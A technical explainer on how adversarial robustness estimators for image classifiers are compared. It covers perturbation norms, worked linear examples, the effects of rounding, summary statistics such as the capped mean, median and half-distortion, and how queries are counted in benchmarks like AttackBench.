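# Comparing adversarial robustness estimators by perturbation distance and query cost

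## What a robustness estimator measures

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "whale" or "turtle", or a file "malicious" or "benign". A neural network classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Networks that handle ordinary inputs well often fail on deliberately altered ones, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, and a model's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep predicting correctly despite such alterations.

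*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) presents two common definitions of robustness. The first is the model's worst-case performance on inputs changed by no more than a fixed perturbation size, epsilon. The second is the mean or median, over inputs, of the minimal perturbation distance, which is the smallest distance an input has to move before the model gets it wrong. Researchers can't compute this distance exactly for most networks, so they run attack algorithms, which search for adversarial examples near an input, and use the distance to the nearest one found as an estimate. An attack used this way is a robustness estimator.

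### The minimal perturbation distance

Let x be an input made of d numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image scaled to between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct class. A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each number, and x + δ is the perturbed input. Evaluators measure the size of δ with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. With p standing for the chosen norm, the minimal perturbation distance is the answer to an optimization problem, given in this form by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*:

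minimize ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to (1) the predicted class of x + δ is not y, and (2) x + δ lies in [0, 1]ᵈ.

Condition (2) is the valid-input constraint. A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so a perturbation that pushes it past either limit does not produce a valid image.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines it as the points where two classes tie for the highest score. If the model classifies x correctly and the valid-input constraint has no effect, the minimal perturbation distance is the distance from x to this boundary.

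Definitions differ on what counts as a successful perturbation. Scionis and colleagues require the model to misclassify the perturbed input, whereas *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) requires only that the prediction change. If the model already misclassifies the original input, the distance is zero under the first definition and positive under the second. Two evaluations of the same model can therefore report different average distances even if they use the same attacks.

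### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the distance has an exact formula. For example, a classifier with two input coordinates, weight vector w = (3, 4) and offset b = −5 has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. Suppose the correct class for the input (2, 1) is the positive one. Its score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5.

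To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to lower the score by 5, so 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −5. By Hölder's inequality, the change in score is at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of w. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore be at least as large as the absolute score divided by the dual norm of w, and some perturbation of exactly that size does reach it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this formula for every p from 1 to infinity.

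| Norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest perturbation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 (largest weight) | (0, −5/4) | 5/4 |
| ℓ2 | 5 (length of w) | (−3/5, −4/5) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 (sum of weights) | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7 |

The ℓ1 solution puts the whole change on the coordinate with the larger weight, and the ℓ∞ solution spreads it evenly. The ℓ0 distance is 1, because changing either coordinate alone is enough if the size of the change is unlimited. These distances all describe the same input and model, so a distance can't be interpreted unless its norm is stated.

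At the boundary, the score is zero, which is a tie rather than an error, and the same is true of real models. Adversarial examples can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum distance but not reach it. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary, so here it would return an ℓ2 distance of 1.02.

The valid-input constraint can also change the smallest perturbation. Suppose that neither coordinate may be negative. The ℓ1 solution, (2, −1/4), is then invalid. The smallest valid perturbation lowers the second coordinate to 0, which reduces the score by 4, and lowers the first by 1/3, which reduces it by the remaining 1. The ℓ1 distance rises from 5/4 to 4/3.

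With more than two classes, the correct class has a separate boundary with each other class. The same formula gives the distance to each boundary, using the differences between the two classes' scores and weights. The overall distance is the smallest of these.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

The score of a deep network is not one linear function of the input, so there is no single w to put into the formula. But a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) use this property in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. For a given x, they find the linear function that holds in its region and use it to calculate two distances: how far x is from the edge of the region, and how far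 x would be from the decision boundary if that linear function held everywhere.

If the decision boundary is nearer than the edge of the linear region, the formula is exact. If the edge is nearer, the network switches to another linear function before the predicted boundary, and the real boundary may be closer or further away than the formula implies. It is then only certain that no adversarial example lies closer than the edge. In normally trained networks, the regions are so small that this guarantee is of little use. The exact case became common only after Croce and colleagues trained networks specifically to have large regions.

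Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for it. Even approximating the minimum distance is hard for the ℓ1 norm. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

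These are worst-case results, and robustness may be much easier to estimate for trained networks. On networks small enough for exact solvers, Marro and Lombardi found that the best of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

### Every adversarial example gives an upper bound

The minimal perturbation distance is the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists, so any adversarial example that an attack finds lies at that distance or further out. The distance an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distance, and a poor search overestimates it.

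In the linear example, an attack that changes only the first coordinate reaches the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 5/3, and one that changes only the second reaches it at 5/4. We can tell that the second attack is more accurate without knowing that the true distance is 1, because both attacks overestimate it. The same reasoning applies to real models. When estimators are compared on the same model, inputs and norm, the one that finds the smaller distance is more accurate.

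The adversarial example must be misclassified and lie in the permitted range, and its distance must be measured from the original input in the stated norm. An attack that ignored the ban above on negative coordinates would give an ℓ1 distance of 5/4, which is below the true minimum of 4/3.

A search that finds no adversarial example gives no bound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that a stronger attack might have succeeded where the first one failed. Lower bounds come from certification, a separate family of methods. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes these methods as supplying a radius within which no adversarial example exists.

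The gap between estimators can be large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked a robust classifier of handwritten digits with DeepFool and with ALMA, an attack based on augmented Lagrangian optimization. The median ℓ2 distance was 5.31 under DeepFool and 1.26 under ALMA. ALMA succeeded on every input, so the true median is at most 1.26, and DeepFool overestimated it by a factor of more than four.

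### Comparing two models is a different problem

The rule that smaller is better applies when comparing estimators on the same model, not when comparing models under the same estimator. If an attack returns a larger distance on model A than on model B, A may be more robust, or the attack may have searched A less well. Both distances are upper bounds, so they do not show which model's true distance is larger.

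Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report results for two networks trained in different ways to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The mean ℓ2 distances are nearly identical under the attack FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), at 1.48 and 1.47, but they are 1.06 and 0.81 under the group's own attack, SuperDeepFool. FMN had overestimated the mean distance by about 40% for the first network and 80% for the second, which hid the difference between them.

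Two estimators can rank the same models in opposite orders. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool rated the image classifier CaffeNet as more robust than GoogLeNet, with average distances of 0.0027 and 0.0019 relative to the size of the input. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, ranked them the other way, with distances of 0.035 and 0.047. Its figures are crude because they used one step size for all inputs, the smallest that fooled 90% of them. DeepFool's ranking is more believable because its distances are smaller, though that does not prove it correct.

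Some models make adversarial examples harder to find without being more robust. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless for finding errors that exist nearby, and Carlini and colleagues stress that it can defeat an attack without removing any adversarial examples. Overestimates of robustness are common, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports them for 13 defenses published after the field had agreed on evaluation guidelines.

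### What an estimator can observe

Estimators also differ in the information they get from the model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attacks, which have access to the model's gradients, from score-based black-box attacks, which receive only class scores or probabilities, and decision-based (or hard-label) black-box attacks, which receive only the predicted class. It also lists transfer attacks, which construct adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target.

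Two operations supply this information. A forward pass runs an input through the network and produces scores. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse and produces the gradient, which says how a small change in each input coordinate would change a chosen output. Scionis and colleagues count either one, for one input, as a query. (Published counts do not all follow this rule.)

In the linear example, a white-box attack gets the score of 5 from a forward pass and the gradient (3, 4) from a backward pass, and the formula then gives the nearest boundary point. A score-based attack has to reconstruct the gradient, which it can do by querying (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1), observing scores of 5, 5.3 and 5.4, and deducing the weights 3 and 4. That takes three forward passes for two coordinates. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the same procedure would need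 3,073 forward passes.

A decision-based attack gets the same class at all three points, which gives it almost no information. It has to find a point on the other side of the boundary and then repeatedly halve the interval between the two sides. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives about 20 queries as the usual number needed to locate the boundary to a precision of 0.001 along a single direction.

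### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Attacks at any level of access have one of two goals. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which is the optimization problem above. A fixed-budget attack tries to cause an error with a perturbation no larger than a given size epsilon, usually by maximizing the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are.

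In the linear example with the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most 5ε. At ε = 0.5, the score cannot fall below 2.5, so a fixed-budget attack correctly fails. At ε = 1.5, the attack can lower the score to −2.5 and succeed, but it may well return a point at distance 1.5 because its objective does not favor smaller perturbations. That distance is a valid but loose upper bound on the true distance of 1.

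Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that papers usually report a success rate at one epsilon for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median distance for minimum-norm attacks. This makes the two kinds of attack hard to compare without some conversion. Dong and colleagues turn fixed-budget attacks into distance estimators by a binary search on epsilon, which requires a new run for every value tried.

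### Distance found and queries spent

A comparison of estimators therefore involves both the distance found and the number of queries used to find it, because an attack can do well on either measure alone by doing badly on the other. For example, an attack that always returns a stored image from another class needs almost no queries, but the distances it finds are very large. An exhaustive search can find much smaller distances but needs too many queries to be practical.

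Published attacks fall between these extremes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven white-box minimum-norm attacks on a standard ResNet-50 network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack fooled the model on at least 99% of the inputs. They counted only gradient computations, so their count excludes forward passes made without a gradient.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradient computations per input |
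|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| C&W (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.21 | 82,667 |

C&W finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool but needs about 3,600 times as many gradients. DeepFool uses the fewest gradients of the three estimators, but its perturbation distance is more than three times that of SuperDeepFool, which needs only 14 more gradients. On this model, SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations than C&W and uses fewer gradients. Choosing between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool involves a trade-off that depends on how many queries the evaluator can make.

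The figures in such a table also depend on when each attack stopped. On the robust digit classifier, cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 quadrupled its median distance, and FMN's success rate fell from 89% to 67.8%. Because an estimator's distance varies with its query budget, the ranking of estimators at 1,000 queries may differ from the ranking at 100.

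## Choosing a distance and averaging it over inputs

An estimator returns a distance for each input, and published comparisons typically cover a thousand inputs or more. To compare estimators, the evaluator has to choose how to measure each distance and how to combine the distances into one figure. These choices vary between papers and can reverse a ranking.

### Norm

A model can be robust in one norm and fragile in another. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined a network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network was still 88.79% accurate when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ℓ2 and ℓ0 perturbations that fooled it were as small as those that fool undefended networks.

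How well an estimator performs also depends on the norm. An adversarial perturbation's size in any norm is an upper bound on the true distance in that norm, but an attack that minimizes one norm usually gives a loose bound in another. In the linear example, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, (−3/5, −4/5), has ℓ∞ size 4/5, while the true ℓ∞ distance is 5/7. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) attribute the SignOPT attack's weak ℓ∞ results to its having been designed for ℓ2. We therefore can't infer the ranking in one norm from the ranking in another.

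### Pixel scale

Image files store each pixel intensity as an integer from 0 to 255, and software rescales these integers before the network receives them. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, report that most networks take values from 0 to 1, but others take −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. They call it a mistake to measure distances after this rescaling, because the results can't be compared across models. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, list three preprocessing conventions in code for ImageNet networks alone. One convention only subtracts the mean of the training images, which leaves the range 255 units wide.

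Converting pixel values from the [0, 1] scale to the [0, 255] scale multiplies ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by 255 and leaves ℓ0 distances unchanged. The common ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, or about 0.031, is 8 on the larger scale. If the software divides each colour channel by a different number, no single factor converts the distances, so the evaluator must convert the images back to pixel values before measuring.

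The ℓ2 norm also grows with the size of the image, because changing each of d coordinates by c gives a distance of c√d. Dividing by √d removes this effect. Dong and colleagues do this for ImageNet, where their networks take images of different sizes. Maho and colleagues do it on the [0, 255] scale, so their distance is the root mean square change in pixel value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates, an ℓ2 distance of 0.31 on the [0, 1] scale is 79 on the [0, 255] scale and 0.20 after division by √d. These conversions don't affect the ranking of estimators on one model, but anyone comparing figures from two papers has to make them.

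### Rounding to real pixel values

Most attacks treat pixel intensities as continuous numbers, so they produce values between the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding these values to the nearest level changes the image slightly. Minimum-norm attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so this change can restore the correct prediction.

Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings and converted the results to integers. Fourteen of the tools lost some of their adversarial examples. The success rate fell from 100% to 10% for C&W, 23% for DeepFool, and 28% for the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method. The tools ran on different models and datasets, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The basic iterative method (BIM), which changes pixels in whole-number steps, lost no adversarial examples.

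*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced C&W, describes a greedy search that runs after rounding and changes one pixel at a time until the image is adversarial again. The search never failed in the paper's experiments, and the reported success rates include it. Bu and colleagues measured 10% for the same attack, which suggests that an evaluator can't count on released code to handle rounding well.

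Rounding also changes the distance. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) derives the expected effect. Let ρ be the ℓ2 size of the perturbation before rounding, n the number of coordinates and Δ the gap between neighboring pixel levels. If ρ is large compared with Δ, the rounding error on each coordinate is roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with variance Δ²/12, and independent of the perturbation. The expected squared distance after rounding is then

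ρ² + nΔ²/12.

For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels on the [0, 1] scale, n is 268,203 and Δ is 1/255, so the second term is 0.34. Rounding error alone would give an ℓ2 distance of 0.59, which is more than most of the attacks in the ResNet-50 comparison above needed to fool the network. The formula fails for perturbations with an ℓ2 size below about 0.1, because nearly every change rounds to zero and rounding removes the perturbation instead of enlarging it.

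The mean distance for boundary projection, the paper's own attack, depends heavily on when the rounding happens. With 100 gradient computations per ImageNet image, it was 0.16 without rounding, 1.43 with rounding only at the end, and 0.28 with rounding at every step and step lengths adjusted to compensate.

Rounding can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the same experiments, an ℓ2 version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance of the input, had a mean distance of 1.11 without rounding, compared with 1.37 for C&W. With rounding, PGD's mean was 1.85 and C&W's was 1.70. Part of this reversal may come from a change in which images PGD fooled, because its unrounded mean covers only 95% of the images.

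Maho and colleagues consider unrounded results a mistake because a real attacker has to submit an image. They are right for attacks on a deployed system, but the continuous problem, which Scionis and colleagues define, is the appropriate one for measuring how far inputs lie from the network's decision boundary. The distance to a rounded adversarial example is a valid upper bound for both problems, because every storable image is also a point in the continuous range, while the distance to an unrounded one may be valid only for the continuous problem. Whichever problem the evaluator chooses, they have to treat every estimator the same way and check the predicted class again after any rounding.

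### Inputs that the model already misclassifies

The remaining choices concern how to combine the distances. For example, suppose estimators A and B attack the same five inputs. The model already misclassifies input 1, and B finds no adversarial example for input 5.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance found by A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Distance found by B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | none |

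Schott and colleagues assign a distance of zero to any input that the model already misclassifies. *Walking on the Edge* drops such inputs before the attack starts. A's mean distance is 2.8 under the first convention and 3.5 under the second.

If the model classifies a share a of the inputs correctly and the rest count as distance zero, the mean distance over all inputs is a times the mean over the correctly classified ones. This factor is the same for every estimator, so including the misclassified inputs can't change a ranking by mean distance. But it moves the median to a lower percentile of the correctly classified inputs, which can change a ranking by median distance. When the model is 80% accurate, the median over all inputs is the 37.5th percentile among the correctly classified ones, and the estimator that does best there may not be the one that does best at the 50th.

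The choice matters more when comparing models, because the zeros mix ordinary accuracy into the measure of robustness. A paper may also use both conventions. Dong and colleagues calculate accuracy under attack over all inputs and success rate over the correctly classified ones, so the two percentages do not add up to 100.

### Runs that find no adversarial example

Many papers report the mean distance over successful runs only. *Walking on the Edge* does so on the grounds that a distance makes no sense for a failure. But attacks tend to fail on the inputs that are hardest to perturb, so an estimator that fails more often can have a smaller mean.

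In the paper's own results, DDN's mean distance over successes on an MNIST network trained to resist attack rose from 1.61 after 20 iterations to 2.12 after 100. The mean rose because DDN's success rate went from 43% to 100%, which brought the harder inputs into the average. More iterations did not make DDN worse, since the share of inputs it fooled within a distance of 2 also rose, from 32% to 48%.

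In the five-input example, B's lead over A depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats its one failure.

| Treatment of B's failure | Mean for A | Mean for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of B's mean | 2.8 | 1.75 | B leads by 1.05 |
| Leave input 5 out of both means | 2.0 | 1.75 | B leads by 0.25 |
| Count it as 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | B leads by 0.2 |
| Count it as 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | A leads by 0.6 |
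| Count it as infinite | 2.8 | infinite | A leads |

Most of B's lead of 1.05 arises because A's mean includes a hard input and B's doesn't. Averaging only over inputs where both estimators succeed makes the comparison fair for those inputs, but it ignores A's success on the fifth input.

Any valid image that the model assigns to another class is an adversarial example, however far it is from the original. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should therefore always succeed, so Cinà and colleagues record its success rate and treat anything below 100% as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. When an attack fails on an input, the evaluator can use the distance to a stored image from another class as an upper bound, after checking the model's prediction for that image with one forward pass.

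The largest distance the input range allows is also a valid bound if the model misclassifies some valid input. On the [0, 1] scale, this maximum is 1 for ℓ∞ and √d for ℓ2. But √d is about 55 for a small image with 3,072 coordinates, so one failure in 100 would add roughly 0.55 to the mean. That penalty is too large when the other distances are around 1, because the mean would mostly reflect the number of failures.

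### The mean over all inputs

Chen and Gu propose the Average Decision Boundary Distance, the ℓ∞ distance from a test input to its nearest decision boundary, averaged over all test inputs. They use it to evaluate RayS, a decision-based attack that searches for the boundary along a discrete set of directions. The measured average depends on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, it was 0.038 under RayS, 0.060 under HSJA (another decision-based attack) and 0.202 under SignOPT. The smallest figure, 0.038, is the most accurate because an attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary but not underestimate it.

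Chen and Gu say that the measure is not valid for the white-box and score-based attacks in their comparison, and leave those entries blank. All of these are fixed-budget attacks, and there are two problems with averaging their distances:

- A fixed-budget attack returns no distance for an input it can't fool within epsilon. With epsilon at 0.031, PGD with 20 steps left the network's accuracy at 51.1%, so about half of the inputs had no distance to average.
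- The distances it does return are mostly set by epsilon. Chen and Gu found that the successful perturbations were all very close to 0.031 in size, so their average would say almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

Neither problem depends on access to gradients. Minimum-norm white-box attacks such as DDN and FMN have no preset epsilon, so an evaluator can average their distances in the same way. Chen and Gu's statement that the measure is "only valid for hard-label attacks" is therefore too broad. The attack labeled CW in their tables is PGD with C&W's loss function, so it has a fixed budget, unlike the original C&W.

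For a fixed-budget attack, an evaluator can first run the binary search on epsilon described above. Maho and colleagues instead search for the best setting of all the attack's parameters for each image, which they call "best effort mode" and acknowledge takes a lot of computation. Either search makes the average distance meaningful for fixed-budget attacks too, though images on which the attack fails at every setting still need a value.

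### The area under the robustness curve

A robustness curve, which Scionis and colleagues write as ρ(ε), shows the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε, for every value of ε. At ε = 0, the curve equals the model's ordinary accuracy, because inputs the model already misclassifies have distance zero. It falls as ε increases.

The area under this curve is the mean distance. To see why, let dᵢ be the distance for input i and N the number of inputs. Input i adds 1/N to the height of the curve for as long as ε is below dᵢ, and nothing after that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/N and width dᵢ. Adding up the strips gives

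∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ dᵢ.

If we cut the curve off at a perturbation size e, a strip can be no wider than e, so

∫₀^e ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σ min(dᵢ, e).

The area under the curve up to e is thus the mean distance, with every distance above e replaced by e. A failure also counts as e, because the curve never drops for that input.

Estimator A's curve is at 4/5 from 0 to 1, 3/5 from 1 to 3, 2/5 from 3 to 4, and 1/5 from 4 to 6. The area under it is 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.8, which matches A's mean. B's curve is at 4/5 from 0 to 2, 2/5 from 2 to 3, and 1/5 beyond 3. Its area up to 6 is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6.

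This capped mean is finite even when runs fail, and it includes every input. But its value depends on the cut-off, and the ranking of the estimators can change with it.

| Cut-off e | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped mean for A | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Capped mean for B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

A leads at low cut-offs because it does better on input 2, which is easy to perturb. B leads at middle cut-offs because it does better on inputs 3 and 4. Above 7, A leads again because the penalty for B's failure grows with the cut-off.

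One of the two main ways to set the cut-off is to base it on what people can see. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses 16/255, above which it considers perturbations visible, and 30/255, above which it considers the object unrecognizable. It divides the area by the cut-off so that the result lies between 0 and 1. One defended CIFAR-10 network scored 51.93% with the lower cut-off and 35.12% with the higher one. Multiplying each score by its cut-off gives capped mean distances of 8.3 and 10.5 pixel levels, so the lower score does not mean smaller distances.

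Scionis and colleagues instead set the cut-off from the results. For their optimality score, the curve ends at the smallest epsilon where every input is misclassified, using the best attack in the pool for each input. In the example this is 6, the smaller of the distances available for input 5. No one has to choose a number, but a single hard input can determine the cut-off, and adding an attack to the pool can lower it.

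### The median and half-distortion

The median distance is the perturbation size at which an attack has fooled the model on half of the inputs. It is 3 for A and 2 for B. Schott and colleagues prefer it because it is robust to outliers and needs no threshold. They count the distance for a failed run as infinite, which doesn't affect the median if fewer than half of the runs fail. For example, B's median is 2 whether its failure counts as 6, 10 or infinity.

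The median does not reflect how far away the harder half of the inputs are. If B had found distances of 50 and 100 for inputs 4 and 5, its median would still be 2. The median also becomes infinite when an attack fails on more than half of the inputs. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots median distance against the number of queries and draws no line for attacks with a success rate below 50%.

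Maho and colleagues use a related measure called half-distortion, the distance at which the model's accuracy has fallen to half of its initial value. If η(D) is the accuracy that remains at distance D, they model it as

η(D) = η(0) e^(−λD), which gives D½ = ln 2 / λ.

Here λ sets how quickly accuracy falls. A model with an initial accuracy of 80% and a half-distortion of 0.2 would have 40% accuracy at a distance of 0.2, 20% at 0.4 and 10% at 0.6. Maho and colleagues report that this curve fits their measurements with an average R² of 99%.

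Half-distortion is the median distance over correctly classified inputs, so it separates robustness from accuracy, and its definition doesn't depend on the exponential model. Under that model, the area under the curve is η(0)/λ. Dividing by η(0) gives the mean distance over correctly classified inputs, 1/λ, which is about 1.44 times the half-distortion. An evaluator who has the individual distances can compute the ratio of the mean to the median, and if it is far from 1.44, the exponential curve describes the data poorly. The curve can't be exact at large distances in any case, because it never reaches zero and the distances between valid images are limited.

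### The success rate at one perturbation size

The simplest summary is the share of inputs that an attack fools within a chosen epsilon. It needs no special rule for failures, because a failed run and a run that finds only a larger perturbation both count as unsuccessful. Scionis and colleagues list the usual reference sizes on the [0, 1] scale:

| Dataset | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
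| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

This summary discards most of the information in the distances. In the example, if the misclassified input counts as a success, A fools the model on two inputs within a distance of 1, and B fools it on one. Within a distance of 2, A still has two successes but B has three. They are tied at 4, and A is ahead again at 6. The ranking of models can also depend on epsilon, as Schott and colleagues found with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.35.

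Even when the order is stable, a badly chosen epsilon can hide large differences. Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with BIM and with NES, a score-based attack. Both reduced its accuracy to 0% at an epsilon of 8/255, but the median distance was 0.002 under BIM and 0.004 under NES. Epsilon can also be too small for an attack to lower accuracy much. Chen and Gu's adversarially trained network had 87.4% accuracy without an attack, 85.1% under SignOPT at an epsilon of 0.031, and 76.8% under HSJA at the same epsilon. The accuracies under the two attacks differed by only 8.3 percentage points, but SignOPT's mean distance was more than three times HSJA's.

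*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* chooses epsilon separately for each model so that the best attack leaves the model with roughly 50% accuracy. This makes it easier to tell attacks apart on one model, but results for different models are then measured at different perturbation sizes.

### Which summary to use

| Purpose | Suitable summary | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking estimators on one model when some runs fail | Capped mean over all inputs | Cut-off rule fixed before seeing the results |
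| Ranking estimators on one model when all runs succeed | Mean over all inputs | Minimum-norm attacks, or converted fixed-budget attacks |
| Describing a typical input | Median | Success on more than half of the inputs |
| Comparing models' robustness separately from their accuracy | Half-distortion | Equally thorough attacks on each model |
| Testing a claim about one perturbation size | Success rate at that size | Size set by the claim |

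The mean distance over successes is safe for ranking estimators only when they all succeed on the same inputs. Otherwise, it should at least appear next to the success rate, so that readers can see how many inputs the mean leaves out.

Publishing the distance for each input lets readers recalculate a comparison with another cut-off or another rule for failures. The software in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark stores each distance and the number of queries spent on it under an identifier computed from the input. Anyone with these records can therefore match two estimators input by input, even if they processed the data in different orders.

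## Counting the queries an estimator spends

The distance an estimator finds depends on how many queries it makes, so anyone comparing estimators has to hold that number equal or report it. Many papers instead hold the number of iterations equal. An iteration is one round of an attack's main loop, and some attacks make far more queries per round than others.

### Why iterations are a poor unit

DDN and FMN make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 1,000 iterations use 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues point out that other attacks restart from new points or tune their own parameters as they run. These steps add queries, but the number of iterations reported in the paper may stay the same.

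The table below gives typical query counts. APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. BB, an attack by Brendel and Bethge, starts from an adversarial point and moves along the decision boundary.

| Component | Example | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | DDN, FMN | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step |
| Separate gradients for two classes | FAB, some versions of C&W | 2 backward passes where 1 would do |
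| A gradient for every candidate class | DeepFool | 1 backward pass per class at each step |
| Restarts | APGD from five random points | The whole run, times 5 |
| Search over epsilon | PGD or APGD as a distance estimator | The whole run, times the number of values tried |
| Tuning of a penalty weight | C&W | The whole run, times the number of weights tried |
| Search for a starting point | BB, many decision-based attacks | Forward passes before the first step |
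| Check of a direction, then binary search | RayS | 1 forward pass if the check fails, about 11 if it succeeds |
| Gradient estimated one coordinate at a time | Simple score-based attacks | d + 1 forward passes per step |

The figure of 11 for RayS counts one initial check and ten halvings, assuming the binary search narrows an interval of length 1 to 0.001. Chen and Gu credit the check with much of the attack's efficiency because it avoids most of the queries that a bad direction would otherwise use.

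Query counts multiply across steps, epsilon values and restarts. If an evaluator runs APGD for 100 steps at each of ten values of epsilon, with five restarts each time and two queries per step, the total is 100 × 2 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 queries, although a paper might describe the setting as 100 iterations. Scionis and colleagues count the queries from every run. One of their attacks uses 1,000 queries for 500 steps, and adding five restarts and nine runs aimed at different wrong classes brings the total to 15,000.

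C&W needs many queries for the same reason. Most implementations default to 10,000 steps and repeat the run to tune the weight that balances perturbation size against misclassification. Such a setting would produce roughly the 82,667 gradient computations in the ResNet-50 comparison.

Counting only forward or only backward passes can also mislead. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues recorded 359 forward and 17 backward passes per image for VFGA, an ℓ0 attack, and 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes for the ℓ2 version of FAB. The two attacks used nearly the same number of forward passes, but FAB used about 95 times as many backward passes and about five times as many queries in total.

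On the same network, the BB attack in the Foolbox library averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes. It fooled the model on only 5.4% of the images, barely more than the model gets wrong without an attack. It seems to have used nearly all of those passes to look for a starting point, and a count of its iterations would not have included them.

### How AttackBench counts

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, counts queries at the model and not inside the attack. This lets it run code from many libraries without editing any of it. The procedure for each attack is as follows:

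1. Wrap the model in an object that forwards inputs and outputs unchanged and keeps a count for each input.
2. Set the count to zero when a new input arrives.
3. Add one for every forward pass and one for every backward pass, whichever part of the attack requested it. Restarts and parameter searches therefore count in full.
4. Whenever the attack produces an adversarial example, compare its distance with the smallest so far and keep the closer one.
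5. When the count reaches the query budget, replace the model's prediction with the correct class and its gradient with zeros.
6. Record the distance of the best example and the number of queries spent.

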